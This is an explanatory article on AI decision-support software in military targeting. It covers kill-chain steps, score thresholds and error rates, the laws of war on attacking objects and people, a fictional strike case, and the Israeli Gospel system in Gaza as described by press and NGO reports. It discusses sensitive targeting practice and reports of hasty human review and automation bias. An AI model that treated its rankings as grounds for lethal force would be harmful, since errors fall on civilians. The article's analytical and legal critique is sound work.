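# AI decision support for military targeting: recommending buildings and recommending people

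## How targeting recommendations are made and what the law requires before a strike

AI decision support for military targeting is the use of software to help armed forces choose what or whom to attack. The software, called a decision-support system, gathers, sorts or ranks information and proposes options, and a person decides what to do with them. The best-documented cases involve the US and Israeli armed forces and strikes in Pakistan, Gaza, Syria, Somalia and Iran.

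A building-level recommendation is a proposal to strike a structure or other fixed object because of what it is or how people use it. A person-level recommendation is a proposal to strike an individual based on an assessment, by analysts or software, of who that person is or what they do. The two need different evidence and checks, and the laws of war treat them somewhat differently.

### From data to strike

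Military planners describe an attack as a sequence of steps called the kill chain. *What is the kill chain*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, lists six: find an enemy object, fix its coordinates and confirm its status, track it, "target" it (choose how to attack it), engage it with a weapon, and assess the result. US forces use the same six words, and *Mapping AI to The Naval Kill Chain* explored how AI might improve each step for ships defending themselves at sea. This list leaves out most of the checking, so this section follows one invented target in more detail. Suppose an army suspects that its enemy stores rockets in a warehouse on the edge of a town.

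The army first collects data. Satellites photograph the town, drones film it, and listening stations pick up phone calls and messages. Nobody can read or watch all of this, so software transcribes and translates speech, and links records that seem to concern the same place or the same phone. Any wrong link will look like a fact to everyone who later uses the records.

The next step is to search for candidates. A program that compares satellite images over time might flag the warehouse because lorries have started to arrive at night. The flag means only that activity there has changed, which would also happen if a vegetable wholesaler moved in. In a system that recommends people, the software gives each person a score at this stage.

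An analyst then opens a target file, which records the target's location, the reason for striking it and the expected civilian harm. Software can fill in much of the file automatically, which saves hours. It can also list unconfirmed inferences alongside confirmed facts without marking the difference, so more senior readers may have no way to tell them apart.

The next step is verification, which means checking that the target is what the file describes and is still there. For the warehouse, that could mean fresh drone footage, an intercepted call about rockets, or a report from someone in the town. Software helps by finding the relevant footage quickly. But the check adds little if it draws on the same data that produced the flag. Seeing more lorries at night would not confirm the suspicion, because that is the pattern that raised it.

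Planners also prepare a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of how many civilians the strike will kill or injure and what civilian property it will damage. This requires knowing who is likely to be nearby, which software helps to estimate. Human Rights Watch, drawing on press reports, describes an Israeli map that divided Gaza into 620 sections, coloured by how fully residents had left each one, and relied on the locations of more than a million mobile phones. Israeli officers told journalists that the map informed what the military could do in an area and which types of weapon it would use. In May 2024 the organisation's researchers found similar data in the source code of the Israeli military's public evacuation website, with population figures that matched a ten-year-old census. The researchers could not confirm what the military used the data for, but they judged phone-mast location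 too imprecise for estimating how many people were in an area, especially because people in Gaza had little electricity to charge their phones and an area full of people with dead phones would look empty.

The choice of weapon depends on the estimate of expected harm and also changes it. Planners can pick a smaller bomb, a different fuse or a different hour, and software can recalculate the estimate for each combination. Striking at night lowers the expected harm at a warehouse, which is probably empty then, but raises it at a house, which is probably full.

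The file then goes to someone with the authority to approve it. Many forces set a civilian casualty limit, which is the highest number of expected civilian deaths at which a commander of a given level may approve a strike. If a strike is expected to exceed the limit, the file goes to a more senior officer. Software may have ranked the files in the queue, and so influenced which targets the commander sees.

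After the strike, analysts assess the damage, usually from aerial images, using image-recognition software to compare the site before and after. They can easily see a collapsed roof, but it is much harder to establish from above whether there were rockets under it or who was killed. If the target was wrong and nobody finds out, the system will record the strike as a success, and the people who could correct the software will never learn of the error.

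### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system only proposes targets, while an autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks them without further human action. A munition that circles over an area and dives on any radar it detects is an autonomous weapon, because nobody approves the particular radar it attacks. Software that flags a warehouse as a target is not, however sophisticated, as long as a person has to approve the strike. The distinction also has legal consequences, because governments that review new weapons for legality do not all agree that software that only recommends targets needs the same review.

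In a statement broadcast in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* (2026), Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when, and that AI tools do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. Two retired generals made similar points to Task & Purpose, a US military news site. Joseph Votel favours using AI in target selection because it can go through data far faster than people can. David Deptula sees the critical distinction as between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it.

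Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a US research group, accepts the definition but doubts that it matters much in practice. The two kinds of system produce the same strikes if the person approves every recommendation, and Khlaaf told Democracy Now! that people under the pressure of war tend to approve what the software proposes without corroborating it. This tendency to accept a machine's output despite reasons to doubt it is called automation bias.

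The disagreement is partly about what counts as a decision. Cooper describes who holds the authority and Khlaaf describes how people use it, so they could both be right about the same headquarters. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) offers a more useful approach. It urges the US Defense Department to judge AI by how and to what extent people keep control of the process, rather than by whether a human is "in the loop" (must approve each action) or "on the loop" (can only interrupt). For a targeting system, this means examining facts that armed forces seldom publish, such as how many minutes the reviewer has, whether the reviewer can see the original evidence, and how often anyone rejects a proposal.

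### Objects, people and a fighter's home

The warehouse is a building-level target. An analyst can test the claim that it holds rockets by looking for the rockets, or for the guards, ramps and vehicles that go with them. The building's location will also still be correct if the analyst needs another week to be sure, although the contents may be gone by then.

A recommendation to target a person is harder to test. Suppose software proposes a man as a member of an armed group because his phone has been in contact with the phones of several known fighters. A camera cannot show whether he belongs to the group. He may be a fighter, a fighter's brother, or the man who repairs their motorcycles. Because he moves around, the army must also establish before a strike that the phone is still his and that he is with it. Human Rights Watch considers phone location data too inaccurate for this purpose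 and notes that people in war zones often change devices and numbers.

A fighter's family home is a difficult case because it can reach a target list either as a building or through the fighter himself. If he runs a command post from the front room, an analyst can propose the house as an object with a military use. If he only sleeps there, the army may instead propose the man and treat the house as the place to find him. The house is then still a civilian object and his family are still civilians, so the estimate of expected civilian harm must include both. The strike also depends on his being home. If he is out, it kills only the other people in the building, whereas a strike on a command post may still achieve something when the commander is away.

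The distinction between recommending a building and recommending a person is easy to miss in a database, where both recommendations end up as coordinates. According to media reports that Human Rights Watch collected, the Israeli system The Gospel, which produces lists of structures, has a category for the family homes of suspected militants. The same reports describe a separate Israeli tool that alerts operators when a listed person enters a location, often the family home.

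### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most of these systems produce a score, and someone has to decide what score is high enough. Understanding that choice requires a few statistical terms, which an example with apples can explain.

A packing plant has 10,000 apples, of which 100 are rotten inside. The base rate of rot, its share of the whole population, is 1 per cent. A scanner scores each apple from 0 to 100, and the plant sets a threshold of 70, so workers pull out every apple that scores above it. The scanner catches 90 of the 100 rotten apples, but it also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 9,900 sound ones, which gives 495 false positives. Only 90 of the 585 flagged apples are rotten, so the precision, the share of flagged items that are correctly flagged, is about 15 per cent.

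The plant could raise the threshold to 90, or it could use the same scanner on a worse delivery, in which a fifth of the apples are rotten.

| Delivery and threshold | Rotten apples flagged | Sound apples flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% rotten, threshold 70 | 90 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | 15% |
| 1% rotten, threshold 90 | 60 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 38% |
| 20% rotten, threshold 70 | 1,800 of 2,000 | 400 of 8,000 | 82% |

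The higher threshold improves precision but lets 40 rotten apples through instead of 10. No setting avoids both kinds of mistake, so whoever sets the threshold is choosing between them. In the last row, most of the scanner's flags are now correct because more of the apples are rotten, although the scanner itself has not improved.

A single figure for "accuracy" can therefore mislead. In the first row, the scanner sorts about 95 per cent of the apples correctly, yet more than four in five of the apples in the reject bin are sound. Anyone who quotes an accuracy figure for a targeting system should say what it is a share of. Khlaaf, for instance, told Democracy Now! that baseline accuracy and reliability run at 30 to 60 per cent, but did not tie the range to a particular system or measure. The range means that between four and seven of every ten flags are wrong only if it refers to precision.

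### The law on what may be attacked

The main written rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. According to WordDisk's *Geneva Protocol I*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, 174 states had ratified it by February 2020, but the United States, Israel, Iran and Pakistan had not. Many of its rules are also customary law, which binds states whether or not they have ratified the treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the rules on the conduct of hostilities exist in both the Protocol and customary law, and that the customary rules cover wars between states as well as wars against armed groups.

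The starting point is distinction. Attackers may direct their fire only at combatants, fighters, civilians who are directly participating in hostilities, and military objectives.

For objects, Article 52(2) sets a two-part test, and the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law stresses that an object must meet both parts. The object must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". An arms depot meets the first part by its nature, and a school with a mortar team on the roof meets it by its use. Because the test depends on current circumstances, the school becomes a civilian object again when the mortar team leaves, and a target file that was correct when it was written may describe an unlawful target months later.

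The United States and Israel both accept this definition in substance, and each has joined a later treaty on mines and booby-traps that repeats it. They may still interpret its scope differently from others. The US government, for example, includes objects that sustain an enemy's war effort, such as oil facilities that fund it, while the ICRC does not.

### When a person may be attacked

In a war between states, soldiers are lawful targets because they are soldiers, whatever they are doing, unless they have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Article 51(3) protects civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Israel's Supreme Court accepted that rule as customary law in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings.

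Under guidance that the ICRC published in 2009, an act counts as direct participation only if it meets three conditions. It must be likely to cause military harm, or death, injury or destruction to protected people and objects; it must cause that harm directly; and the person must do it in support of one side against another. Planting a bomb qualifies, but sympathy and general help do not. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law notes that accusations of support for an armed group, or of indirect participation, do not remove a civilian's protection.

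Armed groups complicate this because they have no uniformed army whose members are legally distinct from civilians. Lawyers widely agree that some members of such a group can be attacked at any time, as soldiers can, but they disagree about which ones. The ICRC's guidance limits the category to people with a "continuous combat function", meaning that their lasting role is to fight or to direct the fighting. Under this guidance, a group's recruiters, financiers and cooks remain civilians unless they also fight. The US Defense Department's law-of-war manual is broader and allows attacks on anyone who is formally or functionally part of a group engaged in hostilities. Its defenders argue that an insurgent group's cook should be no safer than an army cook, who is a lawful target. The usual answer is that an army lists its own cooks, while outsiders have to guess who cooks for an armed group,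 and a broader category exposes more civilians to being attacked by mistake.

This legal dispute affects which people targeting software identifies. A system trained on examples of "members" will look for similar people, so if the examples include the group's civil servants and accountants, it will look for others in those jobs. The people who choose the examples are in effect taking a side in the dispute, perhaps without knowing it exists.

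### Doubt

Under Article 50(1), an attacker who is unsure whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one. Under Article 52(3), an attacker who is unsure whether an object that normally serves civilian purposes is contributing to military action must presume that it is not. The article lists places of worship, houses and schools as examples. The rule for people covers everyone, but the rule for objects excludes those with no normal civilian purpose, such as bunkers.

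Neither provision sets a numerical threshold for doubt, and states do not agree on one. Mina Radončić and Ash Stanley-Ryan, in the Lieber Institute's *The Presumption of Civilian Status in Cases of Doubt* (2025), conclude that the presumption for people generally counts as customary law but that its scope is unsettled. One party to the Protocol declared on joining that the rule applies only where "substantial doubt" remains after an assessment of the available facts. Another state would weigh the remaining doubt against the consequences of not attacking. The United States used to deny in its manual that any such customary rule existed. Under the edition in force in early 2025, commanders are to start from a presumption of civilian status. Critics of the change objected that it went beyond customary law and could constrain the armed forces.

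Scholars disagree about what an attacker may presume when it is unclear whether a civilian's conduct amounts to direct participation in hostilities. Professor Schmitt argues that the attacker may presume it does, since civilians who stay well away from the fighting do not create such doubts. Nils Melzer, who supports the ICRC's position, replies that people often look suspicious because of where they are, for instance when they drive up to a checkpoint. Melzer's argument is stronger for surveillance data, because most of what a scoring system records about a person, such as family, neighbours and daily route, is not something the person chose in order to join a war.

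It is generally agreed that the law does not require absolute certainty. But whoever sets a score threshold decides how much doubt is tolerable for thousands of people at once, before looking at any of them. Human Rights Watch goes further and argues that a system that rates a whole population for suspicion reverses the presumption of civilian status, because it creates a presumption that some civilians are targets. Whether it does so must depend on how the reviewer uses the score. The presumption survives if a high score leads to a proper inquiry that starts from civilian status, but not if the reviewer looks only for a reason to overturn the score.

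### Proportionality and precautions

Even when the target is lawful, Article 51(5)(b) forbids an attack that may be expected to cause civilian death, injury or damage that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". An attack is judged by what the commander could expect beforehand, so a strike that kills more people than anyone foresaw is not automatically a breach. The article sets no ratio of civilian harm to military advantage. A civilian casualty limit determines who may approve a strike, and a strike under the limit can still cause excessive harm if the target is minor.

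Article 57 turns these rules into duties for "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must also give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the harm would be excessive, they must cancel or suspend the attack.

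Article 57 also requires that when several targets would bring a similar military advantage, the attacker choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. This duty should constrain an army more when its software has produced three hundred targets than when it knows of only three, because it then has alternatives to choose from every day.

The United States and Israel both accept that they are bound by distinction, proportionality and the duty to take feasible precautions. Their disputes with critics are mostly about what was feasible and what the commander knew. A precaution is feasible if it is practicable at the time, considering both military and humanitarian factors. Acting quickly is therefore not in itself an excuse for skipping a precaution. If an attack can wait an hour without military disadvantage while someone checks the target again, that check is feasible.

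### A worked case: *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*

*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive account of a fictional strike, combines many of these elements in a single story. Airwars, a non-profit that tracks civilian harm in war, made it with the AI Now Institute and released it in July 2026. It has six stages: sensors and data, surveillance, intelligence and identification, selection, strike, and post-strike assessment. The two groups state that advanced militaries already use the technology, including in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran.

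Two neighbouring countries are at war, and the army of one is watching a town in the other. Over a month, its software has flagged twelve sites for unusual activity. One is a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. The army has drawn a virtual boundary around the centre and logs every phone that enters, which happens dozens of times a day. One of those phones sends a text message, and a language model's translation of it contains the words "launching soon". The analyst on shift does not speak the dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable. The phrase triggers an emergency procedure.

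Telecoms records link the phone to a 30-year-old man called Christo. The army's software rates every resident from 1 to 10 for the likelihood of belonging to the opposing army, and it classes anyone on seven or above as a member. Christo scores exactly seven. Because the threat counts as imminent, the analyst has three minutes to review the evidence:

- Facebook posts that the software classified as potentially endorsing the opposing army, in automatic translation;
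- social media contacts, with about 20 per cent of his Instagram followers and 30 per cent of his Facebook connections in that army;
- six phone calls to its members in two weeks;
- camera footage that places him near one of its main bases three times in recent weeks.

The analyst skips the rest and confirms the score. Commanders quickly sign off and send a drone. The drone's software detects trucks, crates, and four figures, whom it classifies as military-aged males by their size and gait. The analyst recommends an urgent strike before the convoy leaves.

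The evidence against Christo is weaker than it looks. The opposing army is his own country's, so in a town near the front, a great many civilians will have friends in it, will phone them, and will have written something kind about them online. Signs that most of the population shares do little to separate soldiers from civilians. The score also estimates only whether Christo belongs to the army, but the analyst treats it as proof that he is taking part in an imminent attack, a claim that rests almost entirely on two translated words.

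The project's central argument is that such errors carry over from one system to the next. Khlaaf described to Democracy Now! a series of algorithms "chained together, each with their own pitfalls", in which every system feeds the next. Simple arithmetic gives the argument some support. If a recommendation depends on four steps, and each is independently right 90% of the time, all four are right only about 66% of the time.

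That sum leaves out the possibility that a later step catches an earlier mistake, which is the purpose of verification. More worryingly, in Christo's case the first error weakens the later checks. The doubtful translation triggers the emergency procedure, which cuts the review to three minutes, too little time to question the translation. By the time the drone arrives, everyone already believes that the people they are watching are about to launch something, and boxes on a truck seem to prove it. Under Article 57, the obvious question would be whether it was feasible to find another translator.

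An invented case cannot show how often this happens. Khlaaf cites a real one from an Associated Press investigation of the Israeli military. A language model used on intercepted Arabic translated a word for "payment" as something like "payload", and the error put people on a target list. Someone noticed the mistake in time. Khlaaf is concerned about operators who are too hurried to check.

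## The Gospel: recommending buildings in Gaza

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, is an Israeli decision-support system that proposes buildings and other physical objects as possible targets. Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence branch, developed it, and the army first used it in combat during the 11-day war in Gaza in May 2021. It drew worldwide attention in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack on Israel of 7 October 2023. Outsiders know it mainly through official Israeli statements and through officers who spoke to journalists anonymously. These accounts differ on how much of the work the software did and how carefully people checked its output.

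### The shortage of targets

In earlier wars, the Israeli air force struck fixed sites faster than intelligence officers could find new ones. *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023), Yuval Abraham's investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, draws on interviews with seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. Those who had served in earlier wars recalled that the air force struck 100 to 200 targets a day and ran out of targets of military value after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021.

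Finding new targets was slow work. *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation, describes a "target bank" of precise coordinates that Unit 8200 maintained. Analysts had to confirm each finding with at least two independent sources and keep it up to date, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate a target before it entered the bank. In 2019 the army set up a targets directorate, with hundreds of soldiers and analysts, to fill the bank before the next war, according to *Israel's Targeting AI*, a commentary by Noah Sylvia of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Yossi Sariel, who took command of Unit 8200 in 2021, had argued in a book that software could break the "human bottleneck" in this work.

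The target bank ran low again after October 2023. Two people familiar with the operation told The Washington Post that the army used AI to refill it, which allowed the bombing to continue without interruption. Turkey's state-run Anadolu Agency relays an account from +972 Magazine in *İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze Şeridi'ndeki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale* (2026). In that account, the chief of staff told the cabinet two days into the war that the army had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. The chief of staff answered that these were the approved targets. Netanyahu reportedly replied that he did not care about targets and wanted the buildings flattened, and the army then turned to its AI systems. If this account is accurate, Netanyahu demanded more strikes before the army had identified targets for them.

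A shortage of known targets also limits bombing. An army usually finds the most important targets first, so the ones it adds after weeks of strikes are likely to matter less, and a less important target justifies less harm to civilians. Software that refills the list removes this limit without making the new targets more valuable.

### How the system produces a suggestion

In *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, last updated in October 2026, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) describe the Gospel as a technical tool that merges data from separate datasets. They say it suggests physical objects for an analyst to look into because those objects are more likely to have a military link to an armed group.

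*Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel, 2023), a report for the US broadcaster NPR, describes the Gospel as the last in a chain of programs. Tal Mimran, a Hebrew University lecturer who had worked for the Israeli government on targeting, said that the earlier programs gather and classify intelligence, and the Gospel then makes a recommendation to an analyst. According to The Washington Post, the chain includes hundreds of algorithms, which draw on data from drones, F-35 aircraft, underground seismic sensors and intercepted communications. One searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to conceal digging for buried rockets. A former officer said that such tools reduced a week's work to 30 minutes.

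The fabric is a good example of what software can contribute when recommending a building. It is visible and fairly directly connected to a weapon, and an analyst can look at the photograph and disagree. Other inputs are harder to check. Two former military leaders told The Washington Post that an internal audit had found that some of the army's Arabic-language software misinterpreted key slang words and phrases. Such an error could cause a building to be wrongly identified as a weapons store.

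Human Rights Watch thinks the Gospel probably uses positive-unlabelled learning. Programmers give the software examples that analysts have confirmed, such as buildings that held rockets, along with many more buildings that nobody has labelled. The software identifies features that the confirmed examples share, then ranks the other buildings by how closely they match. Human Rights Watch infers this from a 2023 presentation in which Unit 8200's head of AI and data science described a tool for finding people, not buildings.

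A finding from the 2021 war fits that inference. The Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA), a US group that promotes military cooperation with Israel, sent a team of retired American officers to study the war. Their report, *Gaza Conflict 2021 Assessment* (2021), praised the Israeli army's technology and its respect for the law. It also found that the army had not kept records of the sites that analysts had examined and rejected, so it had no data for training its algorithms to recognize what is not a target.

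Those rejected sites would have been the most useful examples. If an analyst finds that a suspected rocket store belongs to a vegetable wholesaler and the army discards that result, its software can't learn from the mistake and will probably flag similar sites again. Without a record of rejected suggestions, the army also can't work out what share of the system's suggestions were wrong. Blaise Misztal, the institute's vice-president for policy, told Brumfiel in December 2023 that the army had "hopefully" fixed the problem since.

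Sylvia doubts that the Gospel produces finished targets. To do so, it would have to accept data in many formats, judge the reliability of each item and estimate civilian harm, and Sylvia thinks commanders are unlikely to trust any software with all of that. Sylvia thinks it more likely that the system marks areas of interest and people build the target. This is close to the army's description, but Abraham's sources said the system generates targets almost automatically. If the system only marks locations, an analyst must find a reason to strike each one rather than simply agree to a completed file.

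Much else about the Gospel is unknown. The army has not published its error rate, the threshold at which an object becomes a suggestion, or the share of suggestions that analysts reject. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the army had used it, or how far officers had combined it with other intelligence. Sources also differ on whether it recommends people. The European Institute of the Mediterranean (IEMed, 2025) describes the Gospel as a system for fixed targets and Lavender as a separate system for people, but Mimran told Brumfiel that the Gospel's recommendations could include individual fighters.

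### Four kinds of target

Abraham's sources divided the targets that Israeli aircraft had struck in Gaza into four rough categories. Human Rights Watch later described these as categories that the Gospel identifies, but the sources were sorting the air force's targets, and their example of what the software recommends was private homes. It is therefore less certain that the Gospel also recommended the towers and public buildings.

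"Tactical" targets are the usual targets of a military campaign, such as armed squads, weapons warehouses, rocket launchers, headquarters and observation posts. The legal status of a rocket launcher is rarely disputed, and the difficulty is usually how close it is to civilians.

"Underground" targets are mainly tunnels. A JINSA report by American officers estimated the network at some 220 miles in 2021 and concluded that it appeared to serve no valid civilian purpose. But many tunnels run beneath houses, and Abraham's sources warned that a strike on one can bring down the homes above it. Even when an analyst identifies a tunnel correctly, the commander may still face a hard judgement about the people living above it.

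"Power targets" include high-rise blocks in city centres and public buildings such as universities, banks and government offices. Three intelligence sources who had helped to plan or carry out such strikes in the past told +972 Magazine that the strikes were meant to shock the population and so put "civil pressure" on Hamas. The security establishment gave a similar reason when the army brought down four multi-storey buildings in the last days of the 2014 war. It said it wanted to show Gaza's residents that nothing was immune any longer, and to press Hamas to accept a ceasefire. In 2023 the army said that all of its strikes had a legitimate military target, and its spokesperson referred to Hamas headquarters and other assets inside residential buildings.

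Human Rights Watch notes that "power targets" is not a concept in the laws of war. The two-part test for military objectives still applies to a bank or university given that label.

The last category is operatives' homes, which the army strikes to kill a suspected member of Hamas or Islamic Jihad who lives there. According to Abraham's sources, no military activity takes place in most of these houses, so the real target is usually the man, even if a system for recommending buildings supplied the address.

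### A tower with half a floor

An officer who took part in earlier campaigns told +972 Magazine that analysts were instructed to look for high-rises "with half a floor that can be attributed to Hamas". In a 12-storey tower with four flats on each storey, half a floor would be two of the 48 flats.

The first legal test is whether the use of those two flats contributes effectively to military action, and a tenant's membership of an armed group does not settle that. A workshop that builds equipment for jamming air defences would meet the test. A spokesperson's office, which the officer gave as an example, normally would not, because publicity alone does not help anyone to fight. A room where operatives meet could meet the test or fail it, depending on what they do there.

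This is a problem for a system that detects links to an armed group, because a link is easier to detect than a military contribution. A former intelligence official told Abraham that every building in Gaza had something of Hamas in it. If that is even roughly true, almost every building is linked, and software could be right about nearly every link it reports while doing little to separate lawful targets from other buildings.

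If the flats do contain a workshop, lawyers disagree about how to treat the other 46. Many military lawyers treat a building as a single object, so military use of one part makes the whole building a military objective. Others treat the flats as separate objects if the attacker can tell them apart and hit them separately. Under the strictest form of the first view, the loss of the 46 homes does not count as damage to civilian property, although any deaths among the residents still count. Under the second view, the commander must weigh the loss of the homes, as well as any deaths, against the value of the workshop.

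The choice of weapon raises the same disagreement. If the 46 flats are civilian objects, an army that can destroy two flats must avoid bringing down all 48 if feasible. Under the strict version of the single-object view, this duty has little effect once the tower is empty. The strike must still offer a definite military advantage, and wrecking the workshop already provides most of it. JINSA reported that Israeli aircraft could hit the specific floor of a multi-storey building that an armed group was using.

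The best-known actual case is the al-Jalaa tower, a 12-storey block in Gaza City that housed apartments, the Associated Press and Al Jazeera. Israel destroyed it on 15 May 2021. The army said Hamas was developing equipment there to interfere with Iron Dome, Israel's missile defence system, but Israel did not present its evidence until 8 June, more than two weeks after the war ended. The retired officers concluded that the tower was a lawful target if the intelligence would have persuaded a reasonable commander. They thought the presence of civilians did not change the tower's status, but did require Israel to take precautions and judge whether the attack was proportionate. They found Israel's judgement of proportionality reasonable because nobody had died and Israel had offered to help with rebuilding.

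Their assessment drew on dozens of hours of conversation with the Israeli army, whose account of the tower's use they largely accepted. They add that the evacuation allowed every senior Hamas member in the building to escape. The military advantage therefore had to come from destroying the equipment and the rooms, which makes it more important to know whether a smaller strike could have destroyed them. Abraham's sources say that al-Jalaa was a power target. One security source said that the army sometimes found something related to Hamas in the high-rises it struck in 2021, but could have hit it with more accurate weapons.

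Motive can change whether an attack is lawful even when the facts about the building stay the same. Pressure on civilians does not count as a military advantage, and Article 51(2) of Additional Protocol I prohibits violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among them. But a target file records how the two flats are used, so a reviewer will see a workshop in a tower whether the planners wanted to destroy the workshop or frighten the neighbourhood.

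*Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) argues that rapid target generation made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. The tower example shows how this could happen without any false entries in the files. Each file would contain a genuine military link, but none would record the reason for preferring towers. Showing that it did happen requires evidence about intent. For 2023, that evidence is largely anonymous testimony about earlier wars, along with public remarks such as the army spokesperson's statement on 9 October that the emphasis was "on damage and not on accuracy". The army maintains that it attacks only military targets.

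### Targets generated and targets struck

The most quoted figures come from Aviv Kochavi, who was the army's chief of staff until January 2023. In an interview quoted by Just Security, Kochavi said that the army used to produce 50 targets in Gaza in a year, and that in May 2021 "this machine" produced 100 in one day, half of which the army attacked. For the later war, Ynet's *Seek and destroy* reported that the directorate produced about 150 targets a day in November 2023. These figures count targets that the army generated, while most other published figures count targets that it struck.

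| Figure | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 50 a year | Gaza targets generated under the old methods | Kochavi |
| 100 a day | Targets generated in May 2021, half of them attacked | Kochavi |
| About 200 | Targets from the Gospel in May 2021 | Press reports, in Brumfiel |
| 1,500 | All targets struck in May 2021 | Israeli army |
| 150 a day | Targets generated in autumn 2023 | Ynet |
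| 2,687 | All targets struck in the first five days of the 2023 war, including 1,329 power targets | Army spokesperson, in +972 Magazine |
| 15,000 | All targets struck in the first 35 days | Army spokesperson, in +972 Magazine |
| 22,000 | All targets struck by mid-December 2023 | Israeli army, in Brumfiel |

Only the figure of about 200 refers to the Gospel alone, and it covers a different and much shorter war. At 100 targets a day for 11 days, with half of them attacked, the army would have hit 550 targets in that war. But a Unit 8200 commander said in a talk at Tel Aviv University that the army had used data science to hit 450, according to The Washington Post. The speakers were probably counting different things, since "data science" covers more than one program. Kochavi seems to have used "machine" to mean the whole targets directorate, with its hundreds of officers and soldiers, so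 the increase from 50 targets a year to 100 a day reflects a large new workforce as well as new software.

Mimran told Brumfiel that a group of 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, while the Gospel and its associated systems could suggest around 200 in 10 to 12 days. That rate is at least 50 times higher, a smaller increase than the factor of about 730 implied by Kochavi's figures.

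It is similarly unclear what the figure of 12,000 from early November 2023 counts. Business Insider took the army's statement to mean that the targets directorate had struck over 12,000 targets and identified thousands more. Ynet reported 12,000 targets "identified" in its headline but 12,000 struck in the article. In The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uses AI to strike over 11,000 terror target in Gaza*, a senior intelligence official credited work on the target bank with more than 11,000 strikes. These are all totals for a department that uses the Gospel alongside many analysts, so the software's share can't be worked out from them.

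Wartime production cannot account for all 15,000 strikes either. At 150 a day, the directorate would have generated about 5,250 targets in 35 days, so the other 9,750 strikes must have come from the pre-war bank, from other units or from repeated strikes on the same sites. The bank is the most likely source of most of the 1,329 power targets in the first five days, because Ynet reports that the directorate entered the war with several thousand targets ready. The Gospel may have helped to compile them in calmer conditions, or analysts may have done so by hand.

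The increase in the rate of bombing is better established. The army struck about 430 targets a day over those 35 days, compared with roughly 135 a day in 2021 and 100 to 120 in 2014. About one in three buildings in Gaza had been damaged or destroyed by mid-December 2023, according to an independent analysis by Corey Scher and Jamon Van Den Hoek that Brumfiel cites.

### The written procedure and the officers' accounts

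The IDF deny that the Gospel selects targets autonomously and that the army uses it to strike in breach of international law. They cite a standing procedure that binds every intelligence officer and sets out a sequence of decisions:

1. An analyst receives the system's suggestion and examines its basis independently, using the underlying sources and any other relevant information.
2. The analyst decides whether the object meets the legal definition of a military objective.
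3. An authorised intelligence officer approves or refuses the target.
4. An operational commander, who belongs to a different part of the process, decides whether to strike after considering legal, humanitarian and operational advice.
5. Before the attack, the army assesses the expected military advantage and civilian harm for that particular strike. The rules do not permit strikes on a whole category of targets.

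Under these rules, a suggestion from the Gospel can never be the sole basis for a target. Mimran and Gal Dahan, another Israeli academic, support the official description. According to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), they call the software's role "very preliminary" and describe a "target room" where lawyers and more senior intelligence officers analyse its recommendations. Mimran says lawyers and commanders sometimes reject a target the machine has proposed and send it back.

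The officers who spoke to +972 Magazine described the same work differently. One, from the targets directorate, said that the staff worked from a checklist, "like a factory", had no time to examine a target in depth, and believed that their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. A former intelligence officer said that a person looked at each target before an attack but did not need to spend long on it. A source told The Washington Post that early in the war about 300 soldiers staffed the target factory around the clock, and that vetting a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender took between three minutes and five hours.

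The claim that reviews were superficial depends on the officers' testimony. Several officers gave similar accounts to different journalists, but each saw only part of a large organisation. The number of targets does not by itself prove that the checks were hasty. If 300 people each worked an eight-hour shift, they had 2,400 hours a day between them, and spending five hours on each of 150 targets would have taken only 750. But they also had other duties and had to review the suggestions they rejected, and nobody has published how many of those there were.

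The testimony does not strictly contradict the written procedure, because an analyst who spends three minutes on a file and a second officer who approves it have formally completed the required steps. The published rules do not specify a minimum time, a number of independent sources or a way to test whether reviewers catch mistakes. Mimran, who defends the process, told Brumfiel that pressure makes analysts more prone to automation bias.

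To examine a suggestion independently, a reviewer must also know what it is based on. The Washington Post reported that analysts could click through to the information behind a prediction, but that the daily reports to senior commanders did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or from human sources. A former senior official was unsure whether even the people who wrote the reports knew the difference. This affects the later steps of review more than the first. A commander who does not know that three findings all come from software may take them for three separate confirmations.

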